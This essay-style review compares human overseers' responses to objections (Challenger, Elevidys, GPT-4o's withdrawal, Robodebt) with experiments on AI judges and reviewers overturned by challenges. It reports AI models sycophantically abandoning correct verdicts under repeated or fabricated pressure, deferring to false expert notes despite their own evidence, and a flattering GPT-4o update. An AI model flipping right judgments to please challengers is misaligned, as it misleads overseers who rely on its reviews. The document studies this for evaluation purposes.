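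Prasad lost his job the day after the FDA lifted the pause. Three anonymous sources in the Washington Post analysis said the White House ordered his removal, but according to the analysis it is unclear whether the reason was his decisions on medicines, his politics or both. On 9 August, Cohrs Zhang (2025) reported in *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA* that he would return to the agency. His departure can't have caused the decision, which came first, but the campaign against him began more than a week earlier and could have influenced it.

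The FDA finished its safety review in November. Elevidys is now approved only for patients aged four or over who can walk, and it carries a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about liver failure (FDA, 2025). The FDA also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year after treatment. The FDA ended up dividing patients the same way Sarepta had in July, which suggests that lifting the pause for those who could walk was reasonable. The outcome doesn't show that the FDA made that decision for good reasons, and shipments had resumed more than three months before the agency added the warning.

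The restriction on other patients has stayed in place while Sarepta collects evidence that might justify lifting it. In March 2026 the company began enrolling about 25 people who can't walk in a trial that adds sirolimus, an immune-suppressing drug (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, *Sarepta Announces Initiation of Screening and Enrollment for ENDEAVOR Cohort 8*, 2026). Sarepta (2026) expects to finish enrolling by the end of 2026 and have 12-week results in early 2027. These patients' families have also lost access to the treatment, but the FDA has not restored it in response to their objections alone.

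### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the standard model in ChatGPT, from the models users could choose. Many users protested immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth or thought of it as a companion. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and they had it again within a week. Altman wrote that it had been a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people depended on them.

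OpenAI described the change as a simplification. GPT-5 would switch automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning, so users would no longer have to choose from a confusing list of models. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for removing GPT-4o, although it had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to the model in April and had acknowledged, days before the GPT-5 launch, that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also kept GPT-4o available to outside developers, which suggests it did not think the model too dangerous to use.

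Judging by the reasons OpenAI gave, withdrawing the model was a product decision rather than a safety intervention, so bringing it back was not capitulation. Customers know which product they prefer, and a company can sensibly change its plans when it learns that it misjudged their preferences.

Protesting users also complained that GPT-5 gave worse answers than expected, which OpenAI could check. Altman confirmed that the automatic switching had failed for part of a day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable. That was a reason to repair the switching, but not by itself a reason to restore GPT-4o.

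If the company had removed the model for safety reasons, the same protests would have been harder to interpret. A user's distress at losing a model is evidence that abrupt removal does harm, and it may also be a sign of the dependency that worried the company. Both are reasons to give users notice and support, but neither shows that the model is safe to keep.

OpenAI gave notice the second time, announcing in late January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It went ahead despite renewed protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more control over tone. The percentage understates demand, since only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then. Families had meanwhile sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, but OpenAI again attributed the retirement to how people used its products.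 Between reversing the decision in 2025 and holding to it in 2026, OpenAI had given users six months with the old model and changed the newer ones in response to their complaints.

### Robodebt

Australian officials made the opposite mistake with Robodebt, a scheme the government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A computer divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while receiving benefits.

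The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. The student's truthful reports of no income now look false, and the system calculates a debt. People could correct the figure by supplying payslips, but some of the debts were years old and the payslips were gone. As in the Challenger case, the burden of proof had moved, and people had to show that they didn't owe money without the government first having to establish that they did.

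The interventions were unjustified from the start. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not comply with social security law. Officials still presented the plan to ministers as needing no new legislation.

Complaints grew quickly after the government automated the process in 2016. The number of complaints was weak evidence by itself, because the system was sending about as many letters in a week as staff had previously handled in a year. Their content was much stronger evidence, because people sent in payslips and bank statements that contradicted the calculated debts. Colleen Taylor, a staff member who worked on these cases, wrote to senior officials explaining how the process produced false debts. Anyone in the department could have tested the complaints by checking a sample of debts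 against employers' records.

The legal objections were equally easy to check. In rulings from March 2017 onward, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, found that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. These rulings were unpublished and settled only the cases before him. An appeal would have led to a published decision with wider influence, but the department did not appeal. It followed the rulings in those cases and kept using the method on everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the government draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it in draft.

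Correcting individual cases in this way may have made the scheme easier to defend, since officials could point to a working appeals process. But people who lacked payslips, or didn't know the tribunal would probably agree with them, kept paying. When an objection exposes a fault in a rule, the overseer needs to re-examine the other decisions made under that rule, including those nobody has disputed.

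The scheme ended only when a court was about to rule. Legal aid lawyers brought test cases in 2019, the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that the method was unlawful, and in November the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The Federal Court then declared, with the government's consent, that one of the debts was invalid. The government had used the method to claim about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It refunded what they had paid and settled a class action. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and it called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

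### Whether the overseer could check the objection

In all four cases, at least one objection contained something that the overseer could check:

| Case | A claim the overseer could check | What a check showed, then or later | What the overseer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Rings had leaked on a warm flight too, so cold was not the cause | Damage was much more common on cold flights | Reversed the recommendation the same night |
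| Elevidys | Patients who could walk showed no new danger | The FDA kept the drug available to them, with a stronger warning | Lifted the pause for them after ten days |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 was giving poor answers | Automatic switching had failed | Repaired the switching and restored GPT-4o |
| Robodebt | Averaging produced false debts and was unlawful | Payslips, tribunal rulings and legal advice supported the claim | Continued for years |

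An objection that an overseer can check may still be wrong. NASA's argument about the warm flight was based on a fact, and it was misleading only because nobody compared that flight with the rest of the flight records. Thiokol's managers could have kept their recommendation for a day while somebody made the comparison. The Robodebt officials had years to make an equally simple check. An overseer should therefore investigate when an objection contains something to check, and decide whether to reverse based on the result.

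How quickly the overseers responded seems to have depended more on who was objecting than on how good the evidence was. Thiokol gave way to its main customer within hours, and the FDA changed course within days, under criticism from families, politicians and activists with access to the White House. OpenAI responded to paying subscribers in about a day. People on low incomes had the strongest evidence and waited longest. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern resembles the extra stoppage time that referees gave to powerful clubs.

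These cases also can't show how often overseers make either mistake. They are famous because something went badly wrong or because the argument was public. If Challenger had landed safely, no commission would have questioned Lund about that evening. Other engineers may have withdrawn similar warnings before flights that returned without trouble. An overseer who quietly kept a correct decision or corrected a wrong one would rarely have faced an inquiry.

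Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Boisjoly had no figure for the risk, and every earlier shuttle with leaking joints had returned safely. The witnesses testified after the disaster, when they had reputations to protect, and they gave conflicting accounts of the pressure. No comparable inquiry has examined Elevidys or GPT-4o, so the public record consists mostly of press reports and the reasons the FDA and the companies chose to give.

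## Experiments on AI judges challenged after their verdict

Experiments on AI judges can measure how often an overseer makes each mistake. An experimenter can record a model's verdicts on hundreds of items with known answers, challenge every verdict, and count how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

### How often verdicts change

*Jagged Judges*, which Meta published in August 2026, is the broadest of these experiments. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on six collections of items. For three of the collections, the models judged whether a chatbot's response was safe. For the others, they judged whether a text was toxic, whether an AI had written it, and whether a reply to a political question hedged or refused to answer. Hedging and refusal were separate questions, so there were seven in all. The models answered each question both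 as a yes/no choice and on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 14 tasks.

Each model first judged every item with nobody objecting, and this answer was the baseline. Where possible, the researchers turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers. A yes/no verdict counted as changed if it flipped, but a score had to move at least two points.

The researchers then tested the baseline in three ways. They measured the effect of repetition alone by asking the same question again, adding random characters that they told the model to ignore, or swapping the order of two opposing arguments. They measured the effect of one challenge by sending a single scripted objection: a bare expression of doubt, a counterargument, a counterargument credited to an invented expert, or a set of arguments credited to three invented reviewers who all disagreed with the verdict. In the longest test, the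 objections continued for ten turns and came either from the scripts or from another model, which read the whole conversation and adapted its arguments.

Repetition changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Challenges changed many more:

| Challenge | Yes/no, after one turn | Yes/no, after ten | Five-point, after one turn | Five-point, after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt | 14% | 27% | 0.5% | 12% |
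| Counterargument | 19% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Counterargument credited to an expert | 22% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Arguments credited to three reviewers | 32% | 44% | 22% | 40% |
| Mixture of the above | 22% | 37% | 9% | 24% |
| Model that adapts its arguments | 31% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, with 25–71% of verdicts changed under scripted challenges and 62–91% against the adapting model. Each range appears to run from the lowest task to the highest, averaged over the nine models. The scripted range matches the results on yes/no tasks for the most effective script, the three invented reviewers. Other scripts sometimes had little effect, and a plain counterargument changed only 2% of verdicts on the five-point version of one safety task. For the adapting model, a verdict counted as changed if any of three persuading models overturned it, whereas one persuader alone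 changed about half of verdicts.

Crediting a counterargument to an expert made little difference. A challenge from three reviewers had a large effect, but it also contained three arguments instead of one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent agreement from that of the extra arguments.

A first challenge changed yes/no verdicts more often than scores on a five-point scale in every category. Part of this difference comes from the counting rule, because a move from 4 to 3 softens the judgment but doesn't count as a change. Yes/no verdicts tended to flip at once or not at all, while scores drifted over several turns. By the tenth turn, the difference had nearly disappeared for the two most effective challenges, so a finer scale offers little protection against repeated challenges.

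The models differed widely in how often they kept their verdicts when challenged. Averaged over all tasks and challenges, xAI's Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% and GPT-5 kept 42%. When simply asked the same question again, Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 9% of its verdicts, the most of any model. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest, 2%, but kept only 51% under challenge. Asking a judge the same question twice therefore doesn't show how it will respond to objections. Testing it on a single task doesn't either, since Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 83% of its verdicts on one safety task and 13% on one of the hedging tasks.

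These figures are not a ranking of quality, because the researchers don't break down harmful and helpful changes by model.

The results also depended on which model was the persuader. As persuader, Claude 4.6 Opus overturned 70% of its own verdicts but 47% of those from other companies' models, while Grok-4.1 Reasoning overturned 19% of its own. If a coding agent and its reviewer run on the same model, the agent may be unusually good or bad at getting the reviewer to reverse its verdict.

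All the rates depend on which items were tested. For most of the tasks, the researchers picked borderline cases because verdicts on easy ones would rarely change. When they repeated one yes/no safety task on a random sample, scripted challenges changed 12–20% of verdicts instead of 18–29%, but models that adapted their arguments still changed 70%. That check covered only one of the 14 tasks, but it suggests that persistent, tailored argument can overturn easy verdicts as well as hard ones.

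### Unsettling a verdict or steering it

A challenge might make a judge doubt its verdict, or it might pull the judge towards a particular answer. Dutta and Moharir tried to separate these effects in a smaller experiment from June 2026. They asked two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs. Asking again changed 1% of the choices, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

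When the challenge favoured the answer that the judges had rejected, they reversed their choice 49% of the time. In another version, the experimenters chose which answer to favour regardless of the judges' choices, so about half the challenges agreed with the judges. The judges then reversed 19.4% of their choices, but these reversals did not move them towards the favoured answer overall. They ended up with that answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request.

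If the neutral request again changed nothing, these figures imply that the judges reversed about a fifth of their choices whether the challenge opposed them or agreed with them. They seem to have taken any challenge as a sign that something was wrong, whatever it argued. A reversal rate of a fifth is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first version, where every challenge opposed the judge. Dutta and Moharir don't explain the gap, so the 49% may depend on details of the set-up and is a poor guide to how often judges reverse their choices in general.

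Appeals to experts were the most effective challenge in both versions, reversing 74% and 32% of choices. Adding an expert's name had little effect in *Jagged Judges*, perhaps because credentials influence newer models less. The comparisons also differ, since Meta's researchers added the expert to an argument, while Dutta and Moharir compared an appeal to experts with an argument.

### Disagreement among judges as a warning sign

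Meta's researchers compared several possible signs that an AI judge's verdict would change when challenged. The best was how far the nine models had agreed beforehand. Verdicts were much more likely to change on items that split the models five to four than on items where all nine agreed. The average strength of this relationship was 0.59, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The consistency of a single model's repeated answers scored 0.42, and how well its answers held up when the arguments were reordered scored 0.37. More agreement went with fewer changes in all 84 combinations of task and challenge, although the relationship was close to zero in one.

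Dutta and Moharir found the same pattern with only two judges. Opposing challenges reversed 43% of choices where the judges had agreed and 75% where they had disagreed, though the judges had disagreed on just 17 pairs. Their stated confidence was no help, because every score fell between 70 and 100 out of 100.

AI judges also changed their verdicts more often on items that divided people. For one of the safety collections, Meta's researchers knew whether the human annotators had been unanimous. In response to the three invented reviewers, judges changed 27% of their yes/no verdicts on unanimous items and 37% on split ones. So some of the instability comes from the items themselves, but judges also abandon verdicts on items where people agree.

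It can be reasonable for a judge to change its mind more readily about a close case. By the odds calculation, an argument that is twice as likely to arise if the verdict is wrong as if it is right lowers a judge's confidence from 55% to 38%, which reverses the verdict, but lowers 95% only to about 90%. However, many of these challenges contained no such argument, and even those that only expressed doubt eventually changed a quarter of yes/no verdicts.

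Checking for agreement takes little effort, since each model is asked only once. When the models disagree, an institution could send the case to a person before announcing a verdict, or examine objections to the verdict more carefully. But agreement predicts whether a verdict will change when challenged, not whether it is right. Nine models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake, and that mistake would be the hardest kind to correct on appeal.

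Meta's researchers didn't test people with the same challenges, so their results can't show whether AI judges give way more easily than human ones. Comparing the AI judges' percentages with those for the people in Asch's experiments or the referees facing crowds would be misleading because the tasks were so different.

### Corrective and corrupting flips

When a judge changes its verdict, the flip is corrective if it moves towards the correct answer and corrupting if it moves away. In the five *Jagged Judges* collections that have accepted answers, 56–63% of flips under scripted challenges were corrupting, as were 70% of those under the adapting model. Corrective flips were a clear majority in only three of 60 combinations of task and challenge. The researchers conclude that challenging a judge nearly always lowers its accuracy, and that its sycophancy seems to outweigh any accurate reassessment.

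The numbers support the claim about accuracy but don't establish the claim about sycophancy. If most initial verdicts are right, most flips can be from right to wrong even when the judge is more likely to drop a wrong verdict than a right one.

Dutta and Moharir report enough figures to show how this happens. They treated a choice as right if it matched human preferences, which they had for 86 pairs. The judges started out right 68% of the time. Under opposing challenges, they reversed 45% of their right choices and 54% of their wrong ones, so a wrong choice was more likely to change. Out of 100 choices, the expected numbers are:

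Corrupting flips: 68 × 0.45 = 30.6

Corrective flips: 32 × 0.54 = 17.3

Corrupting flips make up 30.6 of the 47.9, or 64%, the share Dutta and Moharir report. Accuracy falls from 68% to 54.7%. If the judges had responded to challenges in the same way but started out right only half the time, they would have made 22.5 corrupting flips and 27 corrective ones. Most flips would have helped, and accuracy would have risen to 54.5%.

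That response was still poor, because the final verdicts were about as accurate as a coin toss. A verdict that was right at first had a 55% chance of being right after the challenge, and one that was wrong at first had a 54% chance, so the challenge removed nearly all the information in the first verdict.

The same reasoning can test the claim in *Jagged Judges*. Let a be the share of verdicts that start out right, c the flip rate for right verdicts and w the flip rate for wrong ones. Then:

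Share of flips that corrupt = (a × c) / (a × c + (1 − a) × w)

If we know the share on the left and the starting accuracy a, we can work out how many times as likely a wrong verdict was to flip as a right one, which is w / c. Meta's researchers don't report the starting accuracy, so the table tries several values:

| Verdicts right at the start | w / c if 60% of flips corrupt | w / c if 70% of flips corrupt |
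|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.7 |

A value above 1 means that wrong verdicts were more likely to change than right ones. If the models began with 80% accuracy, scripted challenges were somewhat more likely to change their wrong verdicts, but if they began with 50%, the challenges were more likely to change their right ones. Most of the items were borderline, so the lower values are plausible, but the published results are consistent with either starting accuracy.

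The rise to 70% under the adapting model is also ambiguous. A challenge that overturned every verdict would corrupt all the right ones and correct all the wrong ones, so the share of overturned verdicts that had been right would equal the starting accuracy. As a challenge becomes more effective, the share has to move towards that figure.

*Challenging the Evaluator* is a useful comparison because about half of the first answers were wrong by design. The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions and challenged each answer with a conflicting one from another model. When the first answer was wrong, the challenger's was always right. Across all the kinds of challenge, the models abandoned about 44% of their right answers and 61% of their wrong ones, so they were slightly better than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at telling the two apart. The challenges raised accuracy from 48% to 58% overall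 and improved it on all five sets of questions.

So whether reconsideration helps depends heavily on how often the overseer's original decisions were right. Suppose the reviewer rejects 100 code changes, 80 of them rightly. If people object to every rejection and the reviewer flips as often as Dutta and Moharir's judges did, it will approve 36 unsafe changes and only 11 safe ones. A careful overseer has more to lose than a careless one from being generally willing to reconsider, so it needs to be more selective about which objections can change its decision.

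### Judging in sequence or side by side

The same argument can have a different effect depending on when the judge sees it. The main experiment in *Challenging the Evaluator* compared a competing answer sent as a reply with the same answer shown side by side with the model's own. Both arrangements included the competing answer's full reasoning. The averages across the eight models were:

| | Competing answer arrives as a reply | Both answers side by side |
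|---|---|---|
| Right first answers abandoned | 45% | 31% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 66% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the competing answer more often when it came as a reply, though for two of them the overall difference could be due to chance. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges that Dutta and Moharir used.

Side-by-side judging reduced switches from right answers to wrong ones, but it also reduced switches from wrong to right. When half the first answers were wrong, it was slightly more accurate than presenting the objection as a reply. Its advantage grows as more of the first answers are right. At these rates, an overseer that starts out right 80% of the time would fall to 57% accuracy when the objection arrives as a reply and to 66% when the two answers appear together. Ignoring the objections would do better, keeping accuracy at 80%, but it would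 also leave every mistake in place.

When the model judged the two lines of reasoning side by side, the researchers also asked it to analyse both, but after a reply they asked for only the letter of its final answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from thinking the question through again. An institution can combine side-by-side judging with analysis by giving the decision and the objection to a fresh copy of the model, without saying which came first, and asking it to examine each.

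### Judging a speaker instead of a statement

Overseers usually judge what somebody has said or done, and judging a speaker rather than a statement can change a model's verdict before anyone objects. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) tested five small models on 790 questions that often attract false answers. In one version, the model judged whether a statement answering the question was correct. In the other, it read a two-line conversation in which one speaker asked the question and another gave the same answer, and judged whether the second speaker was correct.

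Three of the models became more inclined to agree. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of true statements but 75% of correct speakers, and it rejected 80% of false statements but only 67% of incorrect speakers. Its overall accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the change. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly less inclined to agree and accepted fewer correct speakers.

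The researchers then told the models that their right answers were wrong, without giving a reason. Accuracy fell sharply in both versions, in some cases to almost zero. Because the researchers challenged only right answers, every flip replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and a model that dropped all its verdicts when challenged would have produced the same results as one that dropped only its right ones.

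In seven of the ten comparisons, the models kept a larger share of their right verdicts when they had judged a speaker than when they had judged a statement, so judging a speaker didn't make the verdicts easier to overturn in general. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, kept 66% of its right verdicts about correct speakers and 29% of those about true statements. The framing mainly changed the models' first verdicts, which a test that only counts reversals wouldn't measure.

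### Deferring to an earlier label

Judges that never receive a reply still often see an earlier opinion, such as a previous reviewer's note or a label from a cheaper first check. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether such a label sways judges that can check the work themselves. Their judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could usually run code, query databases or inspect files before deciding.

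Each judge assessed around 980 pieces of work, first without a label and then with a note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right and true whenever it had been wrong. The percentages below combine all five sets of tasks:

| Judge | Right without the note | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right with the note |
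|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |

All four judges were more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one, but three still became less accurate because most of their original verdicts had been right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was selective enough that its overall accuracy did not change. Claude Opus 4.7 went from being the most accurate judge without the note to the least accurate with it.

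Judges made harmful changes to their verdicts even when they could check the work. In one case an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements. It then failed the agent because it was told that an expert had found otherwise. Brown and colleagues used other models to classify the harmful changes. They found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then deferred in 75% of the harmful changes by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two judges more often invented a problem or stopped looking too soon.

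If an expert who reviewed the case earlier is right 90% of the time and the judge 75%, the judge should normally defer when it has nothing else to go on. But these judges knew nothing about the expert's record, and in the database case the judge had direct evidence that the expert was wrong. A judge in that position should at least look for what the expert might have seen.

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most effective was an instruction not to rely on earlier verdicts. With it, the judge overturned 5% of its right verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones instead of 30%. For a judge that starts out right 75% of the time, the instruction prevents about ten harmful changes per 100 verdicts and loses four or five helpful ones. That makes it worthwhile, but it would do more harm than good for a judge that was right less than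 58% of the time. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other kinds.

The form of the label also mattered. In a related test, judges marked which types of error a failed piece of work contained. They marked many more errors when a note asserted that particular errors were present than when a note asked them to check for the same ones. An institution that passes earlier findings to a judge could therefore present them as points to check.

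### Adding an intervention and dropping one

The overall flip rates combine changes in both directions, but only a change from "unsafe" to "safe" is capitulation, because the judge withdraws an intervention after being challenged. A judge that changes "safe" to "unsafe" has added an intervention.

Several results suggest that judges are easier to talk into a rejection than out of one. On four of the five sets of tasks that Brown and colleagues used, a false note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false note claiming success. For tasks involving files, the rates were 50% and 18%. The exception was a set of software repairs, where the rates were 21% and 36%. This may be because the agents' work already came with passing tests, which made a false claim of success more believable. The five small models that Rabbani and colleagues tested also kept correct rejections more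 often than correct approvals in both versions of the task.

The evidence from *Jagged Judges* is mixed on whether challenged judges flip towards stricter or more lenient verdicts. Across all the yes/no tasks, more flips went towards the stricter verdict, but much of that difference came from the political questions, where the stricter verdict only meant that a reply hedged or refused. On the yes/no safety and toxicity tasks, between 49% and 61% of flips were towards the stricter verdict, while on the five-point versions, between 63% and 78% were towards the more lenient one. These shares depend on how many verdicts started on each side, because a judge that had called everything safe could only flip towards "unsafe".

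For the AI code reviewer, an overall flip rate could therefore overstate or understate how often an angry programmer would get an unsafe change approved. To measure this, a developer should test only the reviewer's rejections, including some wrong ones, and report flip rates for right and wrong rejections separately.

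## Experiments on how AI models treat their own earlier decisions

A language model has access to a conversation only through the text it receives, so an experimenter can delete the model's first answer and ask again, which nobody can do with a person. The experimenter can then test directly whether the model is attached to its earlier choice by asking the same question with and without that choice in view.

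### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this test, mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They reported it in the preprint *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published. Each question named a city and offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded the model's answer and the probability it gave each option. They had used 40,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to match how often the model was right, which was about 76% of the time.

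The model then received the question again, with advice attributed to another language model, which did not actually exist. The prompt stated how often this adviser was right, from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%. The researchers chose whether the advice agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. They also either left the first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". The model then gave a final answer.

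On average, the model's final answer differed from its first in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. These averages include trials in which the advice didn't contradict the first answer. When it did, the rates were 39.2% with the first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. With blank advice, the model never changed an answer it could see, but it sometimes changed a hidden one because answering again doesn't always give the same result.

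To check whether the model was just copying the visible answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted errors but only 8.8% of its own answers, so its answers still depended on the question.

Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Showing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the earlier effect came from a tendency to stay consistent with its own answers. However, this prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The ordinary prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer, which may account for some of the difference in results.

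### How far contrary advice should move a model

Because the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, the researchers could calculate how an ideal Bayesian observer would respond. Let p be the confidence in the first answer and r the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the confidence in the first answer should become:

p × (1 − r) / [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r]

Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Given the disagreement, the probability that the model is right is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The model should lower its confidence by 17 percentage points but keep its answer.

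When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In the example, that would reduce its confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the first answer had only 1.1 times its ideal effect. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this difference, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement.

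An ideal observer switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched much more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row shows the clearest failure, because advice from a coin toss contains no information. Dutta and Moharir's judges reacted similarly to challenges.

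The formula assumes that the model and its adviser make mistakes independently, although the prompt said they had learned from the same data. The experiment also doesn't measure capitulation directly. The contrary advice opposed the first answer whether it was right or wrong, and the researchers don't report separately how often the model changed right answers and how often it changed wrong ones.

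The same model can therefore stick to its earlier answers yet abandon them easily when contradicted. GPT-4o is the clearest example, changing only 0.7% of the answers it could see after blank advice but 83.8% after contrary advice. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was closer to Gemma. After contrary advice, it changed 36.2% of visible answers and 81.8% of hidden ones.

### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

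A model may also overrate an answer merely because the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (ACL 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six open models on multiple-choice questions. They placed an answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of every question, so the model had not chosen most of the answers attributed to it.

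The researchers measured confidence by reading the probability that the model gave to the word "true", asking for a percentage, or asking for a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". On average, confidence was 16, 18 and 27 points higher, respectively, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The paper's summary gives a difference of up to 26%, but the gap ranged from under 2 points to 46 across models. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points.

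Presenting an answer as the user's rather than the model's own shrank the average gap between the models' confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. But the models remained overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidence ratings should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

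Anyone who uses an AI reviewer's confidence to decide which rejections need a second look can easily improve the process by presenting each rejection to the reviewer as somebody else's and asking how likely it is to be right. The users in this experiment supplied an answer without arguing for it, so the result doesn't show that a model will stay objective when a programmer insists that the code is safe.

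Labels of this kind do not always matter. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents that searched a small set of invented documents. One trail of documents led to the answer and another led nowhere. They gave nine of the models either a record of ten searches along the dead end or an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Eight of the nine were less likely to find the useful trail after the dead-end record than after the irrelevant one. The drop was between 4 and 17 points for seven of them and 64 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

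Xiao and Yu then presented the dead-end work as notes, attributed either to the model itself or to a previous assistant. They detected no difference between the two attributions in any of the ten models. Most models had nearly always changed course in the main comparison, which may have left little room for a difference to show. The result still suggests that earlier work can hold a model back no matter who did it, so a new AI reviewer that receives the first reviewer's notes may keep searching in the same wrong place.

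### Investing in a failing division

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials across four studies. In the first study, the model decided alone how to divide the $20 million. After bad results, it gave $4.65 million to a division it had chosen and $5.18 million to one that a predecessor had chosen. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases.

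Staw's participants gave an average of $13.07 million to a failing division they had chosen themselves, whereas o4-mini never gave such a division more than $8 million. The model gave slightly less to a failing division when it was responsible for the earlier choice than when it was not. In the responsible condition, the prompt also warned the model that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have contributed to the difference.

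In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. The model never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division, and it supported the same plan for a successful division only 5.6% of the time. It may therefore have been rejecting plans to reinvest whatever the results, rather than showing good judgement about the failing division.

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy was the vice president and the other could only advise, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they were peers who had to decide together. Barkett and colleagues warn that discussion between models may strengthen a bad decision, although people often expect it to correct one.

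This result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers ran no discussions about a successful division, so they can't show that the peers were responding to failure. The published averages are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the consumer division received 46.2% of the money under the hierarchy and 99.2% from the peers, but only 48.7% overall. With groups of almost equal size, the overall figure should be about 73%. The first two numbers are identical to the escalation rates, which suggests a reporting error.

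In the last study, the prompt told the model to play a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. The division was now declining while its rival grew. The executive had stock options that depended on it and faced a damaged reputation, possible dismissal, a divorce and a child's college fees. The model gave the declining division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

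### What a prompted role can show

The executive study had no control in which the model divided the same money without the life story. Barkett and colleagues instead compared the 69% with an even split. The model also made no earlier decision itself and only read that its character had made one. The executive would profit if the division recovered, so the model's choice to invest in it could have been an accurate portrayal of a conflict of interest. The prompt also asked the model to consider sunk costs, reputation and legacy, which are the pressures the study was meant to test.

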